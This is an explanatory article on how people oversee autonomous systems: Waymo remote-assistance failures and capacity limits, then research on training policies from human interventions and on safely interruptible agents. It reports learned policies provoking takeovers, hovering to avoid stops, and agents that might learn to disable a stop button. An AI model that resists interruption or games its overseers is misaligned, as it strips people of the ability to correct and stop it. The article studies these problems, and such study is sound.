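The Austin case also shows how hard it can be to trace a failure to its source. Waymo had already recalled its software because of school buses; for these cars, a recall usually means a software update. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, some cars stopped for a bus and then drove on before it had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. In footage from a camera on the bus, that software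 fault looks the same as the agent's error in Austin. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator was reviewing in November 2026 happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. If agents gave wrong answers in some of those incidents, a better detector alone would not have prevented those incidents.

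### When thousands of cars need help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go.

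The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many requests for confirmation arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited a long time for an answer. The waiting cars made the already jammed streets worse. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Waymo didn't publish the number of requests or the length of the delays, but a simple calculation shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose 70 agents serve 3,000 cars, which was about the size of Waymo's fleet at the time, and that each request takes an agent 20 seconds. Together they can answer

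70 × 3 = 210 requests a minute

If every car needs help once every five minutes, the fleet generates

3,000 / 5 = 600 requests a minute

At first, the backlog grows by 390 requests a minute. It doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests. The system settles when enough cars are standing still for the rest to generate only the 210 requests a minute that the agents can handle. With five minutes of driving between requests, that is

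210 × 5 = 1,050 cars driving, and 1,950 standing still

Each car then drives for five minutes and waits for more than nine. The table repeats the calculation for other intervals. It leaves out random bunching, which would lengthen the waits when the agents are nearly at their limit.

| Driving time between requests | Requests a minute if nobody had to wait | Time per request, including the answer | Cars standing still |
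|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 50 | 20 seconds | 17 |
| 15 minutes | 200 | 20 seconds | 65 |
| 10 minutes | 300 | 4.3 minutes | 900 |
| 5 minutes | 600 | 9.3 minutes | 1,950 |

Service collapses with little warning as requests become more frequent. When each car makes one request an hour, the agents are busy for less than a quarter of their time, and even at one every 15 minutes nearly every car is moving. At one every ten minutes, almost a third of the fleet is stationary. Each request might be reasonable by itself, but the shared cause makes thousands of cars uncertain at the same moment.

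This example is more severe than the San Francisco blackout, because cars in other cities would not have needed extra help. Suppose only 1,000 of the 3,000 cars were in the affected area. They would generate 200 requests a minute, and the agents could answer only ten more a minute. If each of the other 2,000 cars asked for help just once an hour, that would add 33 requests a minute, and cars in cities with full power would have to wait too.

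A company would need 200 agents to keep up with 600 requests a minute, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of requests. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when the service was new, and that it was now sending its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

This is probably the right remedy for traffic lights, because the answer would be much the same at each junction in the blackout and asking 7,000 times would reveal little. But it also means that fewer people check the car's decision when it is wrong. A fleet could also save a lot of work by passing one agent's answer to every car facing the same situation, but a mistake like the one in Austin would then spread to all of them.

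### Closed lanes on the freeway

Remote agents can respond only to the requests they receive, and a road closure that the software doesn't recognize won't trigger one. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

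Elliot Slade was a passenger in one of the cars that month. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), he describes signs, lights and cones ahead. The car tried to move into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car followed it, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo". The car left the construction zone and took an exit into a residential area. Slade and his fiancé feared for their lives. His account doesn't mention a way to stop the car or contact with a remote agent, so it is unclear whether he had either option.

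Waymo stopped driving on freeways, updated the software and began to return in late June. After the update, the cars were better at recognizing construction zones and responding to emergency vehicles there, and they slowed down when they might be in one. Waymo also gave remote agents more ability to help once a car was inside a closure, when it had already put workers at risk. The filing doesn't specify what the agents could do.

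The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, so the last three incidents came after another attempted fix.

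On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the DMV cited three cars that had entered an active closure on Route 101 on 5 November and one that tried to get around a police traffic break on Interstate 280 the next day. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* adds that the DMV considered the restrictions and corrective measures that had followed the May incidents.

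Neither Waymo nor the DMV said in their public statements about the November incidents whether the cars had sent requests for help, so it is impossible to tell where human assistance failed. If the cars sent no requests, the gate that triggers them failed, and more agents would have made no difference. If the cars did send requests, the agents may have answered too late or wrongly, in which case the company would need to change its staffing, training or tools.

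The police had more success on Interstate 280 than they did in May, because they could block the car with their own vehicles. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them while others clear a hazard from the road. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes how the driverless car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, then settled back into line after officers closed the gap. One officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

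The officers blocked the road, which changed the car's observation to one its software could handle. A driving system may not be able to interpret a shouted order or the purpose of a traffic break, but it has been trained extensively to avoid hitting the vehicle in front. But this method requires a person to drive into the path of a moving car.

Gestures are safer for the officer, but the car can lose sight of them more easily. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at a junction, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating its software for such junctions on 6 November. A human driver would normally remember the instruction during the few seconds the officer was out of sight. An operator who directs a machine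 by signals needs to know whether each signal stays in force until the next one or lapses as soon as the machine can no longer detect it.

### The companies' safety record

Waymo responded to the ban by also suspending driverless freeway trips in its other cities, but it kept serving ordinary streets. It told reporters that the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. A specialist in the car can act without waiting for a request, but keeping that person alert is again a problem. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban.

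The company's strongest reply is its overall record. It calculates that its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 95% fewer serious ones. These cases don't contradict those figures. The Austin car hit nobody, the blackout caused delays, and a car can enter many closed lanes without encountering a worker. Someone choosing between a Waymo car and an average human driver should give more weight to the crash figures than to a few alarming videos.

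But the figures measure the cars and their human helpers together, so they don't show how much either contributes. They also combine all kinds of driving, and the risk in freeway construction zones may be much higher than the average. To measure the human contribution, a researcher would need to know how often the cars request help, how often the helpers' answers are wrong, and what the cars would have done without those answers.

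All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their agents intervene. They may have commercial reasons, and a high rate wouldn't necessarily be bad, since a cautious car might often request help it didn't need. But the rate determines how close a fleet is to being overwhelmed. Two fleets could have identical crash records even if cars in the first need help once an hour and cars in the second need it every 15 minutes. In the earlier example, the second fleet would have almost no spare capacity when the lights went out.

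## What a policy learns from being overridden

When a person brakes for a policy whose weights are frozen, they prevent one crash, but the policy does not learn from the intervention. If the car passes the same broken-down vehicle on 20 trips, the person has to brake on all 20.

A policy learns from being overridden only if a program records the intervention and then resumes training. A useful record contains, for every step, the observation, the action the policy proposed, whether the person was in control, what the person did and what happened next. The intervention signals that the policy should stop what it was doing, and the person's action shows what it should do instead.

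Suppose a car can turn left, go straight or turn right while accelerating, coasting or braking, which makes nine possible actions. An operator stops it when it accelerates straight at an obstacle. The stop rules out one action but doesn't rank the other eight. If the operator then turns left and brakes, the record shows the action the operator chose, but not whether another would have been as good or better. Methods for learning from interventions differ mainly in which of these two signals they use and how much weight they give it.

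### Early methods

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used human blocking to prevent accidents during training. The researchers chose an outcome in each of three Atari games to count as a catastrophe, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced any action that was about to cause a catastrophe, and the learner received a penalty each time. A second network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and did the blocking for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

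There were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. The blocking network had to stay on permanently because learners that were penalized but not blocked kept causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the network lost what it had learned about how bad catastrophes were unless it caused one from time to time. The human labor required was the larger problem, since Saunders and colleagues estimated that some other Atari games would take years of a person's time.

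Two years later, in *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues trained a driving policy on people's corrections. The person lets the policy drive, takes over when the car gets into an unsafe position and keeps control until it is safe again. Only the actions from these takeovers are added to the training data, and the policy learns to imitate them. An older method, DAgger, chose at random at every step whether the person or the policy controlled the car, which can make the controls feel delayed and worsen the person's driving.

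On a real car driving around simulated parked vehicles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road in 5,000 recorded steps. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while a policy that imitated only ordinary driving had one collision and left the road six times. The test was too small to support firm conclusions. HG-DAgger also never marks the action that made the person step in as a bad one, so a policy could learn to recover from a mistake without learning to avoid it.

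HACO, a method from Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, uses both signals and no reward from the simulator. At each takeover, it raises the estimated value of the person's action and lowers that of the policy's. It also charges the policy a cost for the first step of the takeover:

cost = 1 − cos θ

θ is the angle between the two actions. In the earlier blending example, the policy's action was (0.5, 0.4) and the operator's was (−0.5, −0.8), which gives a cost of 1.94 out of a possible 2. If the policy had already begun the right correction when a slow operator took over, the cost would be close to zero. But the angle does not depend on the strength of the actions, so a policy that brakes at a tenth of full force when the operator brakes fully has a cost of zero.

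The penalty was essential. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover, the trained car stayed at its starting point. When they removed it, the car drove straight for the edge of the road, because it had learned to make the person take over. Neither car completed a test trip, though the researchers trained each version only once.

With the proper cost, HACO trained for 30,000 steps in MetaDrive, or about 50 minutes, and the person drove for 8,316 of those steps. The policy then completed 83% of trips on 50 new maps without help. An ordinary reinforcement-learning policy completed 82%, but it needed a million steps and had roughly 2,770 safety violations in training, compared with 30 for HACO. HG-DAgger completed 4% of trips, and a variant that gave takeovers more weight completed 64%.

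The new maps came from the same generator as the training maps, so the result is good evidence of how the policy handles new road layouts, but not new kinds of danger. When Li and colleagues trained HACO in one CARLA town and tested it in another, it completed 35% of trips. The HACO policies also drove slowly and often gave way, because people usually rescued the car by slowing it down and the policy learned that habit.

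### The lander that never lands

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, work out what happens when a stop is the only signal. A supervisor watches the machine and can press an emergency stop, which ends the run. The function φ(s, a) is the probability of a stop when the machine takes action a in state s. A policy's intervention rate is then

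I = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a), summed over all states and actions

where d(s, a) is the share of its time that the policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. Training that penalizes interventions looks for the smallest I.

Treating the numbers d(s, a) as coordinates makes each policy a point, and all possible policies together fill a flat-sided shape with many dimensions. Because the intervention rate I is a weighted sum of these coordinates, its lowest value always occurs on the surface of the shape. The minimum may be at a corner, which represents a single way of behaving, or along an edge or a flat side, where countless policies have the same intervention rate.

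How much a policy can learn from being overridden depends on which actions the supervisor stops. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only one policy avoids being overridden. If the supervisor stops only a particular mistake in a particular state, nearly every policy does, including useless ones.

The paper's example is the Lunar Lander game, in which the supervisor stopped the craft whenever it came down too fast near the ground. A policy can avoid these stops by landing gently or by staying away from the ground. The policy trained with RLIF, an earlier method that only penalizes interventions, learned to stay away. It had a very low intervention rate but never landed. RLIF does not reward landing. Among policies that avoid stops, it favours those with the most varied actions, and a policy can probably vary its actions most high above the ground, where no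 action leads to an immediate stop.

### Staying close to the earlier policy

The remedy that Pronovost and colleagues propose, called RIFT, starts from an earlier policy π₀ that already has some skill, for example from imitating demonstrations. It looks for the policy π with the highest expected value of

Σ γᵗ [−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω D(π, π₀)]

D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in the current state, and is zero when the probabilities are identical. The weight ω is small, 0.001 in Lunar Lander, so avoiding a stop matters much more than staying similar. Similarity matters mainly when comparing policies that avoid stops equally well.

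The effect appears in a simplified case where the lander chooses once per game between a gentle landing, a fast landing that always leads to a stop, and hovering.

| | Earlier policy | Penalty only | Penalty and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle landing | 60% | 50% | 98.4% |
| Fast landing | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Hovering | 1% | 50% | 1.6% |

Both methods eliminate the fast landing. The penalty alone doesn't distinguish between the other two behaviours, so a method that favours variety chooses them equally often. RIFT keeps the earlier policy's 60-to-1 preference for landing over hovering.

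In the full game, the supervisor was a program that stopped the craft when an action was clearly worse than the best one. The next table shows how often each method's policy landed successfully when the program stopped the craft late, as a slow human would.

| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

A late stop penalizes whatever the craft is doing at that moment, which may be unrelated to the mistake, but RIFT can fall back on the earlier policy. RIFT also performed well when stops were mistaken. When 80% of otherwise good runs ended in a mistaken stop, RIFT succeeded 92% of the time and RLIF 47%. The two methods had similar success rates, 61% and 59%, only when 99% of good runs were interrupted.

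RIFT produced behaviour that nobody had demonstrated. In one test, the supervisor stopped descents at speeds the expert used. The new policy descended more slowly than both the expert and the earlier policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

The mathematical guarantee is narrower than these results suggest. The best policy under this formula won't be stopped more often than the earlier one, but it may not do the task better. Whether it does depends on the information built into the earlier policy. When Pronovost and colleagues applied RIFT to a policy that had learned only from stops and landed about half the time, its success rate barely changed. They also prove that no rule for choosing among the policies that avoid interventions is right for every task.

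In CoinRun, an agent with a misgeneralized goal runs right and ignores the coin. A supervisor who stopped it only near enemies would leave that behavior unchanged, and training that kept the new policy close to the earlier one would preserve it. To correct this, the supervisor would have to stop the agent for passing the coin.

The experiments also used far more supervision than a person could easily give. Training took 2.5 million steps, which is almost 70 hours at ten steps a second.

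### How people actually intervene

Simulated supervisors usually react to a single bad action, but real people don't seem to. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm in three tasks. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, but takeovers came after the robot had stopped making progress for a while. A method that penalizes the last action before a takeover will therefore often penalize the wrong one.

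The corrections were worse than both the actions of a well-trained policy and complete demonstrations by people. Sometimes the person was following a different plan from the robot's, such as gripping an object from the other side, so copying every correction exactly could teach the robot to mix the two plans.

Q-OIL treats a correction as a hint. It adds a small bonus to the reward for the person's actions, so that the policy tries similar ones, and the bonus matters less as takeovers become rarer. This could easily backfire. Learning algorithms pass value back from each step to the one before, so the bonus would also raise the value of the mistakes that led to the takeover. The policy would then learn to provoke its supervisor, like the HACO car that drove for the edge of the road. To prevent this, Q-OIL keeps two value estimates:

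target for the optimistic estimate = reward + bonus + γ × (ordinary estimate for the next step)

The policy learns from an optimistic value estimate that includes the bonus. The ordinary estimate leaves the bonus out, so the bonus can't spread to the values of earlier states. When a two-armed robot had to put a bottle in the side pocket of a bag, Q-OIL completed 15 of 30 trials, and the strongest alternative completed none. In a task that involved pouring coffee beans, Q-OIL completed seven of ten trials, and the strongest alternative completed three.

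In traffic, the cause of a takeover can lie seconds before it. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied takeovers by the safety drivers of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou. Training starting at the moment of takeover hardly improved the policy, because by then it was too late to recover. The method instead finds the first moment when another road user did something very unlikely given the policy's past experience, and creates varied training scenes around it. If it finds no such moment, it discards the case, since drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to the policy.

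They rebuilt the cases in a simulator and trained on fewer than 5% of them. When a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road, the policy had no collisions, whereas one trained on plain replays of the recordings collided in 45% of cases. When another car overtook and cut in, the collision rates were 6% and 42%, respectively. The improved policy got stuck in 18% of the crossing cases, but excessive caution alone did not explain its lower collision rates.

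### Whether people have to intervene less

A policy that learns from interventions should need fewer of them. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv et al., 2025) measured this on four tasks with real robot arms, including hanging up a mug and folding a towel. The robots learned by imitation, and a monitor called a person when a run seemed to be failing. The robot then retraced its movements to an earlier point while the person put the objects back. The person then showed it what to do.

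After two rounds of retraining, ARMADA's human intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, an older method in which a person watches all the time. ARMADA's success rate rose by 25.9 points on average, more than four times the gain with Sirius. The comparison of intervention rates slightly overstates ARMADA's advantage, because its rewinding required more human help at the start, so its rate had further to fall. People still had to tidy up after each failure.

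Those figures come from the same setups that supplied the training data. Yu and colleagues ran one test in a new scene. Three robots practised folding a towel in three scenes with different distracting objects, and the retrained policy then had to fold it in a fourth. Success there rose over three rounds, faster than when a single robot had practised in a single scene. The three robots collected more varied human corrections, but also more than twice as many, so it is unclear whether variety or quantity helped. The test measured only success, so there is no evidence that people had to intervene less in the new scene.

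*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning and automates most of the help the policy gets. At regular points, a scheduler gives control to the policy or to one of two automatic helpers. One moves the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and the other follows a plan for the task, using estimates of where the objects are. A person steps in mainly when the robot gets into an unsafe state. The table gives averages over five tasks on a real arm.

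| | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL (a person corrects the robot) | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

If a person controls the robot 0.77% of the time, that is less than a minute of a two-hour training run. But the robot had help in 56.04% of steps, nearly all of it automatic. When the researchers removed the helper that follows a task plan, the robot never succeeded in either of the two tasks they tested. Some of the effort people once spent operating the robot therefore now goes into preparing its helpers.

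The evidence that the policy itself improved is better. In Lin and colleagues' ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51% during training, while its success rate rose from zero to 88.33%. They report no tests outside the training scenes, so their figure for human control describes only supervised training and can't predict how much help the robot would need after a distribution shift. The intervention rate also means little without the success rate, because a policy can fail at its task without anyone intervening.

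### Learning that ignores interruptions

Operators sometimes override a policy that has done nothing wrong. They may stop a car for a test, or because its battery is flat or a road is closed for an hour. The policy shouldn't change its behaviour in these cases, but it may. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, warn that an agent that loses reward when interrupted may learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the stop button. They call an agent safely interruptible if it learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. Roughly, it should learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it.

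Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Suppose a car can take a long road, which earns 6 points, or a short road that leads to a junction. Carrying on at the junction earns 10 points and turning back earns nothing. For the time being, an operator makes the car turn back on half of its trips. With no discounting, two common algorithms value the short road differently:

Q-learning: value of the best next action = max(10, 0) = 10

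Sarsa: average value of the next actions taken = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Q-learning learns to choose the short road, as it would without the operator, but Sarsa learns to choose the long road, in effect avoiding the operator. A simple fix is to have Sarsa use the action the policy would have chosen at the junction instead of the one the operator imposed. Sarsa's value for the short road then rises to 10.

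Q-learning's immunity requires a limited number of situations that the agent can tell apart. The agent must also keep trying every action in every situation despite the interruptions. If the operator turned the car back on every trip, the car would never discover the 10 points. The learning steps must shrink at a suitable rate. Finally, an interruption may replace the agent's action but must not change the rewards or how the world responds.

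A neural network that drives from 259 continuous readings doesn't meet these conditions, so the proof doesn't cover it. The difference between Q-learning and Sarsa still offers some guidance. PPO, which trained many of the driving policies discussed earlier, learns from what followed each action, including the operator's interventions, so it would need a fix like Sarsa's. SAC estimates the value of the next step from its own policy's actions, which makes it more like Q-learning.

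Recording interruptions incorrectly can undo this protection. If the program records each interruption at the junction as the end of the episode, half of the trips along the short road appear to earn no reward, and Q-learning's estimate also falls to 5. Pronovost and colleagues saw this effect in Lunar Lander when they set the penalty for a stop to zero but recorded each stop as the end of the episode. The policy still learned to avoid stops, until its success rate collapsed. RIFT instead records the run as cut short and adds the estimated value of the state in which it stopped.

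Safe interruptibility can also lead to a worse choice. If the operator will always turn the car back on half of all trips, the short road really is worth only 5 points, and Sarsa makes the better choice. A safely interruptible car would keep taking that road and being turned back. Before training on an override, a developer therefore needs to know whether the operator was correcting the policy's driving or had some other reason, which a log of button presses doesn't record.
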